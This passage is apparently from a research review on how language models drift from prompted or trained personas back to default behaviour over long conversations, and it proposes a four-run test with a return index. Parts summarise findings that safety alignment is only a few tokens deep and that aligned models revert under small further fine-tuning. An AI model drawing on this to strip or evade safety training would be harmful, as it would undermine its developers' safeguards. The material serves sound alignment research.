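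Results from individual conversations are noisy. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) had models track quantities such as budgets and stock levels over 100 turns, with a question at every turn. Average accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns, although the questions did not get harder. When a correct summary replaced the conversation history, accuracy stayed more than 50 percentage points higher. An early mistake can carry over into every later answer, so the smooth decline in the average could easily come from sudden failures at different times in different conversations.

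But Şenol found that monitoring a single 100-turn conversation could reliably detect only very large drops, because each turn gives just one right or wrong answer. A fall in accuracy from 60% to 40% between one set of 20 answers and the next is still within the range expected by chance. Sampling many answers at the same point in a conversation would help, because researchers could then estimate how likely a failure was at that point.

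## Do trained dispositions last longer than prompted ones?

A character trained into the weights should, other things being equal, outlast one that exists only in a prompt, because added text dilutes the prompt but doesn't change the weights. But weights only determine how a model responds to its context, so a trained disposition can weaken when the context changes, as the assistant persona does in therapy-like conversations. Post-training also uses far less text than pretraining, and may make only shallow changes to what the model learned first.

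### An influence that added text does not dilute

In the odds account, training sets the prior odds and the conversation supplies the evidence. In the invented example used earlier, the premise overtakes the default at the twelfth token. If more training makes the initial odds in favor of the default 100 times larger, this takes 23 tokens. With the discount that Bigelow and colleagues apply to later evidence (α = 0.5), the same extra training raises the number from 129 tokens to 515. Training can therefore delay a departure from the default, but it can't prevent one if the context keeps supplying evidence.

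An experiment without any training gives some idea of how much avoiding dilution helps. In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told models to change their style partway through conversations of 5, 16 or 24 turns. They gave the new instruction as ordinary text, through activation steering, or through their own method, which stores the instruction outside the visible text, where selected attention heads can access it. It also corrects for length, so a longer conversation does not automatically reduce the instruction's weight. GPT-4o mini rated how much better the replies fit the new style than the old one.

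| Form of the instruction | Qwen3 30B, all lengths | Qwen3 30B, 24 turns | Llama 3.1 8B, all lengths | Llama 3.1 8B, 24 turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 0.44 | 0.34 | 1.18 | 0.96 |
| Activation steering | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.55 | 1.38 |
| Stored outside the text | 0.82 | 0.65 | 1.52 | 1.34 |

Activation steering and the stored instruction both beat the text prompt at 24 turns, although their replies were of slightly lower quality. Activation steering is the closest of the three to a change in the weights, since it works like a change to the prior. On Qwen3, its score at 24 turns was 6% below its average, compared with 21% for the text prompt. On Llama, the drops were 11% and 18%. The stored instruction lost as much as the text prompt on Qwen3, so protecting it from dilution was not enough to keep its effect steady.

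### Rewarding a model for staying in character

Chat models that play patients with depression or anxiety often recover implausibly fast, sometimes within a few replies. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this through training. They had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters play patients talking to a therapist, students with a preferred way of learning, and strangers getting to know each other. A larger Llama model judged whether each line conflicted with the character's description. During reinforcement learning, the smaller model generated conversations and received a reward for lines that fit the description.

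The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate lines from existing simulated conversations. The table shows how many of the patient's lines fit the description in new conversations of different lengths.

| Lines in the conversation | No extra training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 74% | 67% | 95% |
| 20 | 68% | 57% | 90% |
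| 40 | 64% | 47% | 88% |
| 60 | 57% | 52% | 88% |

Reinforcement learning made the patients much more consistent at every length, but it is less clear whether they lost consistency more slowly. Between 10 and 60 lines, the score fell by 8 percentage points with reinforcement learning and by 17 without it. But contradictions became 2.6 times as common in the trained model (5% to 12% of lines) and 1.6 times as common in the untrained one (26% to 43%). The trained model was probably tested on only about ten conversations at each length, so its decline could also be due to chance.

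The untrained model showed little fading in the other two roles. As conversations got longer, its consistency stayed between 80% and 85% when it played students and rose from 49% to 71% when it played strangers. After reinforcement learning, the model scored at least 97% in both roles at every length.

Training can make a character less stable. Supervised fine-tuning made the patients less consistent than no training, perhaps because many of the patients in the example conversations had drifted. A third method, which learns from lines labeled as good or bad, did even worse, reaching only 17% at 60 lines.

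The experiment also doesn't compare a trained character with a prompted one. The description stayed in the prompt throughout, so the model learned to follow descriptions more closely, not to be a particular patient. The test also closely resembled the training, with the same roles, the same four lengths, and the same score that had served as the reward. That score favors bland replies, because a line that reveals nothing about the patient can't contradict the description. In a separate evaluation, the trained patients scored only 35% for informativeness.

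Sixty lines of one or two sentences come to perhaps 2,500 words. Abdulhai and colleagues followed untrained models for up to 300 lines, but did not follow the trained one that far. Over these longer conversations, the untrained Llama and Mistral models contradicted their descriptions more often and their own earlier lines less often. The researchers suggest that lines that depart from the description tend to agree with one another. If so, these models settled into a different character, which the conversation then supported, rather than becoming erratic.

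### Officials and students, with and without a prompt

In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-OSS 120B on transcripts of public meetings to speak like specific judges, school board members and councillors. For some versions, they also labeled what each speaker was doing, such as proposing a motion. They then ran simulated meetings and used a classifier to predict which official each line belonged to. They measured drift as the change in the classifier's accuracy between the first and last tenth of a meeting. The average absolute drift was 0.128 for models with only a prompt and 0.080 for fine-tuned ones.

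Fine-tuning reduced drift in 12 of 18 comparisons, but 18 coin flips would give at least 12 heads about 12% of the time. The improvement in the average comes entirely from four comparisons, those for GPT-OSS and Qwen in the simulated court. In that setting, the classifier's accuracy for GPT-OSS with only a prompt dropped by 0.45 and 0.38. In the other 14 comparisons, average drift was slightly higher with fine-tuning (about 0.072) than with only a prompt (about 0.058). The court also had the least data of the three settings, with ten hearings.

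The program kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of the discussion, however long the meeting lasted, so these meetings did not test whether a prompt keeps its effect in a long context either. Fine-tuned speakers often became easier to recognize as a meeting went on. Merrill and Srivastava think this is because the training examples included earlier dialogue, so the later parts of a simulated meeting resembled the training data more than the opening did.

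The tests with parts of the prompt removed are more informative. For each official, another classifier judged whether a generated line could really be that official's. The table shows the proportion of lines that passed for models that received the action labels.

| Prompt | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 32% | 64% |
| No description or examples of the speaker | 32% | 70% |
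| No list of topics | 17% | 49% |
| No prompt | 9% | 34% |

Without any prompt, the fine-tuned models were about as convincing as the other models were with the complete prompt, so training can replace a prompt, at least by this measure. But the fine-tuned models' scores fell by almost half when the prompt was removed, so what they had learned still depended partly on context.

In the paper's figures, removing only the material about the speaker harmed neither group, although the text reports a sharp drop for models without fine-tuning. If the material made no difference even when it was present, we can't use this measure to determine how long its influence lasts.

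Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EduPersona*, tested whether models keep a persona after its instructions are gone. They fine-tuned three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters to play students with ten personality types, such as very neurotic or not very conscientious. These models kept their traits in a ten-turn English lesson. The best, based on Qwen3 8B, averaged 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, and all three stayed at 0.8 or higher in turns 6 to 10. GPT-4o, which had no such fine-tuning, averaged 0.48 and fell below 0.50 in the later turns.

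This is the clearest sign that a trained character can continue without a prompt, but it comes from comparing different models. Qwen3 8B without fine-tuning would have been a better control in the same lesson. GPT-4o, like the agent Paul, had lost its instructions, so its return to the default is consistent with every view. The result does not show that a trained character outlasts a prompted one whose description is still in the context.

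The lesson was also close to the training data, because Zhu and colleagues based the simulated teacher on the same collection of classroom dialogues that supplied the fine-tuning examples. Ten turns is also a short test, given that Gaston and Lestat faded over about a hundred rounds with their descriptions still in place.

In their tests of single replies, highly conscientious and highly open students were the hardest to portray consistently, with scores of 0.73 and 0.78 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.90 for very neurotic ones. A pull toward the assistant does not easily explain this result. The first two personalities are, as the researchers point out, the most like a helpful assistant, so such a pull should have made them easier to portray.

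In a fairer comparison, researchers would train a character into one copy of a model, describe the same character in the system prompt of another copy, and give both the same few hundred everyday requests in a format that the training did not include. A third copy without the character would show whether either of the others was returning to its default.

### How far into a reply the training reaches

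If post-training is only a thin layer, a trained model should sometimes predict text much as it did before post-training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured this for safety training. They compared chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the corresponding base models, which had been through pretraining only. Both versions read the same prewritten harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. At each position k in an answer, the researchers computed

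D(k) = D(P_chat(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ P_base(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁))

where x is the request and y₁…yₖ₋₁ is the part of the answer before that position. Under this form of teacher forcing, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

Safety training had therefore changed these models' predictions far more at the start of such an answer than later in it. This supports the idea of a thin layer, but the evidence covers only two small models from 2023 and 2024 and one kind of text.

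A chat model starts a new reply at every turn, and training has its largest effect at the start of a reply. A shallow disposition could therefore reappear at each turn of a long conversation and still disappear partway through a single long reply.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation for the pattern. Given the opening words of a refusal, a base model can already predict the rest, because refusals in ordinary text continue in much the same way. Training adjusts the weights using gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the model's errors. The later words leave little error to correct, so their gradients are small and training mainly changes the opening. The paper's proof covers training that starts from a base model and uses either example replies or pairs of better and worse replies.

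More recent work suggests that training can also change a model's predictions later in a response. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method for training reasoning models whose predictions on safety data still diverge strongly from the base model's at later token positions, but diverge very little on general data. A large divergence shows that the predictions have changed, but not that the model would return to its trained behavior after leaving it.

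### Does further training bring the old model back?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that pretraining pulls models back in a different sense, when someone trains an aligned model further rather than as a conversation grows. They call a model elastic if a simple procedure, using much less data than the alignment training did, can return it to nearly its original behavior. Elasticity includes resistance, the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original distribution, and rebound, the tendency of more deeply aligned models to return faster when training is reversed.

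The theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. Suppose that the model has to compress a large pretraining dataset D₁, a small alignment dataset D₂ and an even smaller new dataset D₃. As D₃ grows, the model compresses both of the others less well, but not equally. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly it compresses D₁ and D₂, and l is the size of D₃ relative to D₂, then approximately

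dγ₂/dl ∝ k · dγ₁/dl, with k = |D₁| / |D₂|

If the pretraining dataset is a thousand times larger than the alignment dataset, the fit to the alignment data worsens on the order of a thousand times faster than the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end. A spring's stiffness represents the size of its dataset, and its stretch represents the change in KL divergence between the model and that dataset. The same force acts on both springs, so the weaker one, which represents the alignment data, stretches more.

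The derivation assumes the model fits all three datasets together, each weighted by its size. In practice, developers train on them one after another, and the last dataset can change a model's behavior far more than its size would suggest. Otherwise, post-training would hardly work. The theorem is therefore a weak basis for predicting the effect of a few more training steps.

In their experiments, further training degraded the aligned behavior quickly until the model was close to its pretraining distribution, and then much more slowly. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. Models that had received more training on positive examples did better at first but got worse faster when the researchers then trained them on negative ones.

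That last result could occur without an elastic force. A model that strongly favors positive replies makes larger errors on negative examples, so each training step on them changes it more. The negative examples also trained the model in the same direction as its supposed return to pretrained behavior. One could isolate a pull toward pretraining by training aligned models on material unrelated to the aligned behavior and checking whether that behavior moves toward the base model's in particular.

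A follow-up, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), argues that the reversion is triggered more by training examples with large gradients, where the aligned model's predictions differ most from the training text. This may be useful for choosing safer training data, but examples with large gradients change a model the most in any kind of training, whether or not the model is elastic.

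### What more training does to old defaults

Training can also change how readily a model follows a premise that conflicts with what it has learned. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tracked this during instruction tuning, when a base model learns to carry out requests. At intervals, they gave the model passages that contradicted well-known facts and checked whether it answered from the passage or from memory. They also asked it to alter famous sayings, for example by completing "Absence makes the heart grow" with a phrase ending in "heavy" instead of the usual "fonder".

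For Llama 2 7B, reliance on the context rose from 30% to 60% early in training and then fell to about 35%. Meanwhile, the model kept improving on standard tests, including one of reading comprehension. On a set of invented world events, its accuracy rose from 40% to almost 90% before beginning to decline. The researchers saw the same rise and fall with two other models and with three sets of training data. Telling the models explicitly to put the context first did not prevent the fall.

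They trace the decline to a mixture of two kinds of training examples. In some, the answer appears only in the context, such as which instrument a fictional girl called Emmy played. In others, the context repeats an answer the model already knows, such as which instrument Einstein played. Early in training, the errors are largest on the first kind, so the model learns to use the context. Then the second kind dominates the gradients, and the model can reduce its remaining errors there by relying more on memory.

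Removing all the examples without a context did not prevent the decline. This fits the explanation, because many of the remaining contexts repeated facts the model had already learned. Goyal and colleagues also proved that the same sequence occurs in a simplified one-layer network. Their remedies, such as selecting or altering training examples, helped only partly. The models date from 2023, and developers have since changed post-training considerably, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown. But the experiment shows that more post-training can make a memorized default harder to displace with a prompt.

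Text memorized in pretraining can also survive a lot of later training. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on openly licensed English text, with a version that other developers had trained on another 30 billion tokens, mostly in Danish. They gave both models the first 50 tokens of documents from the English corpus and searched the entire corpus for matches with the output. The proportion of outputs containing at least 50 consecutive tokens from the corpus was 13.6% for the original model and 11.4% for the version with more training.

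The drop was small partly because a third of the additional training text came from the original corpus. The 30 billion tokens also amounted to only 1.5% of what Comma had already processed. A larger amount of entirely new text might have erased more.

The model's default language changed much more than its memory of the English corpus did. With no prompt, the newer model wrote mostly Danish, and only 1.9% of its outputs contained a long match with the English corpus. When Barmina and colleagues prompted it with a single common English word, the proportion rose to 6.5%, compared with 10.9% for Comma.

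## How to measure a return to defaults

Most experiments on fading premises lack a comparison that would separate the three views. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had a baseline without a character but did not test reminders, while Leins and colleagues tested reminders but had no baseline. A better test would include both and control for the effect of adding any text at all.

### Four runs on the same inputs

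The test uses four runs of one model, with the same user messages in the same order.

| Run | Premise in the context | What the run measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed | Once, at the start | How well the premise holds |
| Restated | At the start and again at every turn | What the model does at that turn with a fresh premise |
| Baseline | None | What the model does at that turn by default |
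| Unrelated | An unrelated premise of equal length, at the start | The effect of having any such text in the context |

If the premise is a description of Gaston, the unrelated premise could be a description of a lighthouse of the same length in tokens. If the lighthouse description also makes the replies less like an assistant's, then part of the Gaston description's apparent effect is unrelated to Gaston. All four runs should use the same other instructions, because these can support the default, as the general instructions in Paul's software did.

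The user's messages should favor neither the premise nor the default, unlike the recipe requests and the interviews in the experiment with Gaston. Their order matters too, because the effect of a difficult question near the end could look like fading. Luz de Araujo and colleagues generated each conversation twice, with the questions in a different order each time.

### A return index

At regular intervals, the experimenter asks each run the same test questions and scores the answers for a trait, such as how much they sound like Gaston. The scores from three of the runs give a return index:

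return index = (restated − observed) / (restated − baseline)

All three scores come from the same turn. The index is 0 if the model follows the old premise as closely as a fresh one, and 1 if it behaves as though it had never received the premise. In this invented example, the trait is scored from 1 to 5.

| Round | Restated | Observed | Baseline | Return index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 0.06 |
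| 20 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 0.34 |
| 60 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.72 |

By round 100, the model has gone almost three quarters of the way back to its default. Comparing scores from different turns could give a very different answer. If a hundred rounds make the model worse at playing any character, and the restated score falls to 3.0, the index at round 100 is 0.7 / 1.6, or 0.44, because some of the decline also occurs when the premise has just been restated. If the baseline score rises to 2.3 instead, the index is 1, because the observed run no longer differs from the default.

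The index is unreliable when the premise has little effect to begin with. An error of 0.2 in the observed score changes the index by 0.06 if the restated and baseline scores are 3.2 points apart, but by 0.5 if they are 0.4 apart.

### Return or general decline

A lower score for sounding like Gaston does not establish that the model has returned to its default. The model might have slipped into another character or begun to write incoherently. To tell these apart, the experimenter needs several scores for each answer, such as boastfulness, formality and clarity. Each run then has a position in a space with one dimension per score. If r, o and b are the positions of the restated, observed and baseline runs, the index becomes

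R = (o − r)·(b − r) / |b − r|²

and the off-axis component is

E = |(o − r) − R(b − r)| / |b − r|

R measures movement along the line from the restated run to the baseline, and E measures movement away from that line. Suppose the restated and baseline runs both score 4.5 for clarity, and the character scores are those from round 100. If the observed run scores 4.4 for clarity, R is 0.72 and E is 0.03, which is a partial return. If it scores 2.1, R is still 0.72 but E is 0.75, because the model has lost clarity as well as character. Random variation also makes E larger than zero, so the experimenter should compare E with its value for repeated runs of the same kind.

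Luo and Laban used a simpler measure of drift. They converted a model's answers before and during a conversation into vectors and computed 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors. This measures how far the answers moved from the starting point but not in which direction. A model playing a client could get the same score for starting to talk like an adviser as for becoming incoherent.

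KL divergence from the starting point has the same limitation. Suppose that right after the premise, the altered word has a probability of 60%, and the original word and a third word have 20% each. Later, the altered word has 20% and one of the other two has 60%. The divergence from the first distribution is 0.44 whichever word gained, but the model has moved back toward its default only if the original word gained.

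Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, solve this problem by choosing a target distribution and measuring how much closer a context brings the model to it. They use the Wasserstein distance W, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the probability moved times the cost of moving it. For film ratings, moving probability from 4 to 5 costs less than moving it from 2 to 5. With the baseline as the target, their method gives a return index for whole distributions:

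[W(restated, baseline) − W(observed, baseline)] / W(restated, baseline)

Measuring each answer's probability can detect changes that don't alter which answer is most probable. When Nguyen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B false statements about countries' official languages, some of the statements made the false answer much more probable without making it the top answer. Checking only the top answer could miss a partial return to defaults in the same way.

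Experimenters should also choose traits using one set of answers and measure their decline using another. The traits that differ most in one sample differ partly by chance, so the differences tend to shrink in the next sample even if nothing has faded. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) identifies effects in one group and estimates their decay in another. In its conversations, a user's personal disclosures rose to a high level and then fell back for four turns. Depending on the model, 38% to 78% of the effect on its behavior remained after those turns.

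### Returns to memorized text

When the default is a memorized text, the experimenter can compare the output with the text directly. Exact match is a poor measure because it stops at the first difference. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, use near-verbatim block matching instead:

1. Find the longest run of words that the output shares with the original, then search the text on either side in the same way.
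2. Join neighboring blocks if at most 2 unmatched words separate them in each text, and discard blocks of fewer than 20 words.
3. Join the remaining blocks across gaps of up to 10 words, and discard those of fewer than 100 words.

The lengths of the gaps in the two texts must also differ by no more than 1 word in the first round of joining and 3 in the second. The final score is the number of matched words, excluding the gaps, divided by the length of the original.

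Suppose someone changes a line of a famous speech and a model continues from there. It writes 4 words that fit the change, 90 words of the original, 3 words of its own and another 80 words of the original. Exact match gives this continuation a zero, just as it would if the model had followed the new line to the end. Neither passage from the original reaches the 100-word minimum alone, but block matching joins them across the 3-word gap and counts 170 of the 177 words, or 96%.

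Ahmed and colleagues set such strict limits because they wanted to prove that a text had been in the training data. In a test of returns, the experimenter already knows the text and can accept shorter blocks. In the sign-up notice from *The Nation*, the model went back to the memorized wording after a slip, but this example would fail the 100-word minimum because the whole continuation was only 50 tokens long. Block matching also misses passages that the model reproduces out of order.

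Block matching applies to text the model has already written, but estimating how likely a return is requires probabilities. A single teacher-forced pass gives the probability of each token in a continuation, and the product of these is the probability of that exact continuation. But a model can return to a text without reproducing it exactly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) adds up the probabilities of all continuations within a small edit distance of the original, which are those that differ from it by only a few inserted, deleted or replaced tokens.

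In one example, an early Llama model had a 14.3% chance of continuing a passage of *The Great Gatsby* exactly. Two slightly different continuations had probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7%, so the chance of a near-verbatim continuation was at least 35.8%.

Adding up the probabilities of every near-verbatim version is impossible, because more than a trillion sequences differ from a 50-token text in at most two tokens. With random sampling, a reliable estimate of a near-verbatim probability of 0.1% takes about 100,000 samples. Cooper and colleagues use a form of beam search that finds the most probable versions with about as much compute as 20 samples. Their total probability is a lower bound on the true near-verbatim probability.

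This measure can be misleading. For example, if the premise changes one word of an anthem, a continuation that keeps the new word is one edit away from the original, so it counts as near-verbatim even though it follows the premise. The experimenter therefore has to separately check the words that the premise should affect.

### Three ways to collect the answers

The experimenter can let each run write its own replies, feed the same text to all four, or insert test questions into stored conversations.

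| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free generation | Whether users would see a return, and whether the model's own text helps to preserve the premise | Whether a change comes from the premise or from the replies that followed it |
| Teacher forcing | How much the premise still affects each prediction when the rest of the text is the same | Whether the model would have written that text |
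| Probes in stored conversations | How answers to the same question change as the conversation before it grows | Whether the trait would appear without the question |

*A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) gives a way to measure one part of a prompt under teacher forcing. For a fixed reply y₁…y_T, it computes

Φ = Σ [log P(yₜ | full context, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log P(yₜ | altered context, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

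where the altered context changes only the part under study. The sum is the total effect on the log probability of the reply, and the individual terms locate that effect within the reply. If the terms shrink toward zero at words that the premise should still affect, the premise is losing its influence.

The choice of fixed text affects the result because a reply from the baseline run already sounds like an assistant, which weakens the premise, while a reply from the restated run strengthens it. Using replies from both runs would show how large this effect is.

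Dialogue conditioning and the snapshot-then-probe method both rely on stored conversations, which also let the experimenter change the premise afterwards. The experimenter could delete the premise from the observed run's conversation and ask a test question. If the answer still sounds like Gaston, the model's earlier replies are preserving the character. The experimenter could also put Gaston's description before the baseline run's conversation and ask a test question. If the answer still sounds like an assistant, the accumulated replies are probably outweighing the description.

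### Reference models and judges

The baseline must come from the same model that is being tested. Dongre and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the reference for every model. It had the user's original goal in its context, so this reference was closer to a restated run by a different model than to a baseline. Llama and GPT-4.1 also split text into different tokens, which complicates any comparison of their next-token probabilities. The paper reports GPT-4.1's divergence from itself as below 0.05 in one place and about 0.7 in another, so the amount of noise is unclear.

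Trait scores usually come from another language model acting as a judge. The return index stays the same if the judge rates every answer half a point too high or uses only half of the scale, but errors that differ between runs can distort it. In the restated run, for example, the model may repeat phrases from the description it has just received, and the judge may wrongly score this as good acting. The judge should therefore rate answers in random order, with no labels showing which run or turn they came from.

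People should also check a sample of the ratings from every run, including ratings of late turns. In the study by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, one author rated 250 responses. The overall kappa was 0.65, but agreement on general tasks was near chance. The judging criteria for those tasks also included whether the response fit the character, so the scores combined the quality of the response with how well the model played the role. A score for the off-axis component should exclude fit with the character.

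### When each run changes

Averaging over many runs can make sudden changes look like a smooth decline, so the experimenter should also record when each run returns. One could define a return as the first time a run's index exceeds 0.5 and stays above it for the next two checks. Some runs will end before this happens. Statisticians call these runs censored, because we know only that they had not returned by the time they ended.

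The Kaplan–Meier method uses the information from censored runs without guessing what would have happened later. It estimates the proportion of runs that have not yet returned by turn t as

S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ)

where dᵢ is the number of runs that return at turn i, nᵢ is the number still under observation just before it, and the product covers all turns up to t. Suppose that 10 of 100 runs return at turn 5, another 20 stop for technical reasons, and 7 of the remaining 70 return at turn 8. The estimate is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Treating the interrupted runs as successes would give 83%, and leaving them out entirely would give 79%.

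*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) used this method in a version of the marshmallow test, in which children can have one treat now or two if they wait. The agents could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait until the end for a larger one. Across 84,540 runs with eight models, agents took the small reward in 17.6% of all runs, and in 6.2% of all runs they took it right at the start. Over a third of the failures therefore came before there was any history that could have caused them.

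Bogdanov and colleagues also modeled the risk at each step:

log [h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = αₜ + Xβ

Here h(t) is the chance that a run fails at step t if it has lasted until then, αₜ lets the risk differ from step to step, and Xβ represents the experimental conditions. In the four-run test, such a model could show whether restating the premise lowers the risk equally at every turn or mainly late in the conversation, as dilution would suggest. *Time-To-Inconsistency* found that the risk of failure changes over a conversation, so a single rate per turn would be misleading.

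The marshmallow task ended at the first failure, but a conversation can continue after the model drops a character. Experimenters should keep recording, because a model that returns to the character without a reminder would be evidence against a strong pull toward the assistant persona.

### Exponential or power law

A good way to tell an exponential decay from a power law is to compare the influence of the premise at distances that double each time:

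local exponent = −log₂ [influence at 2t / influence at t]

The exponent stays the same at every doubling for a power law and doubles each time for an exponential. These are the values for the three curves used earlier to extend the data on prompt influence.

| Tokens after the premise | Exponential, half-life of 84 tokens | Power law, α = 0.6 | Uniform attention, 30-token premise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
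| 100 to 200 | 1.19 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 200 to 400 | 2.38 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 400 to 800 | 4.76 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The poems that Marklová and colleagues studied were too short for such a comparison. The fitted curve for the prompt's influence was at about 0.020 after 100 tokens, and the 95% interval for its final level ran from 0 to 0.0165. The influence could therefore have been falling toward zero or already close to a permanent level.

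Noise can produce a false plateau. Squaring a noisy difference gives a positive result on average even when the true difference is zero, so the curve levels off above zero. Xiang avoided this by multiplying differences from separate passages, whose errors are independent and cancel on average.

In the trained Qwen2.5 0.5B, the decay still flattened somewhat but did not stop. The local exponent in the first layer dropped to 0.24 at the last doubling because attention to the prompt fluctuated by about 30% around its expected decline, and that doubling happened to fall in a shallow stretch. Measuring several doublings is therefore more reliable than relying on the last one.

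Even a clear power law would not identify the cause, because dilution and learned relevance can evidently produce similar curves. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) reports that the influence of earlier text in human language decays approximately as a power law, in ten corpora from six language families. A model could learn this pattern from its training data. But learning cannot explain the decay in Xiang's untrained networks, and that decay hardly changed when the passage's sentences were in random order.

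### What each view predicts

The three views predict different scores in the four runs. The predictions for a pull and for dilution assume that the user's messages are neutral.

| Run | Pull | Dilution | Accumulated context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed | Moves toward the baseline | Moves toward the baseline as the premise's share of the text shrinks | Moves toward whatever the conversation resembles |
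| Restated | Also slips toward the baseline, but more slowly | Stays near its first score | Moves with the conversation if the reminders are too weak |
| Baseline | Stays at the default | Stays at the default | Leaves the default if the conversation is unlike an assistant's |
| Unrelated | Soon matches the baseline | Any difference from the baseline fades about as fast as the premise does | Moves with the baseline |

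The restated run can separate a pull from dilution, but the observed run cannot, because both predict a return index that rises with little off-axis movement. If dilution is the whole explanation, a freshly stated premise should work as well at round 100 as at round 1. If there is a pull, the restated score might fall from 4.6 to 3.4. The return index partly hides this fall because it uses the restated score as its starting point, so researchers should report the four scores along with the index.

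The restated score could also fall because the model treats its own assistant-like replies as evidence for the default. To rule this out, the experimenter can repeat the test with the same neutral text in place of the model's replies in all four runs. The restated run should then still move toward the baseline only if there is a pull toward the default.

The baseline run is the most informative one for studying accumulated context, and the experimenter should vary the type of conversation. In a therapy-like conversation, the baseline score might rise from 1.4 to 3.0, and the observed score might also end at 3.0. The return index would then be 1, even though neither run ended at the model's original default. In an interview that keeps treating the model as Gaston, the observed score should stay high however long the conversation lasts, and even the baseline run may begin to sound like him.
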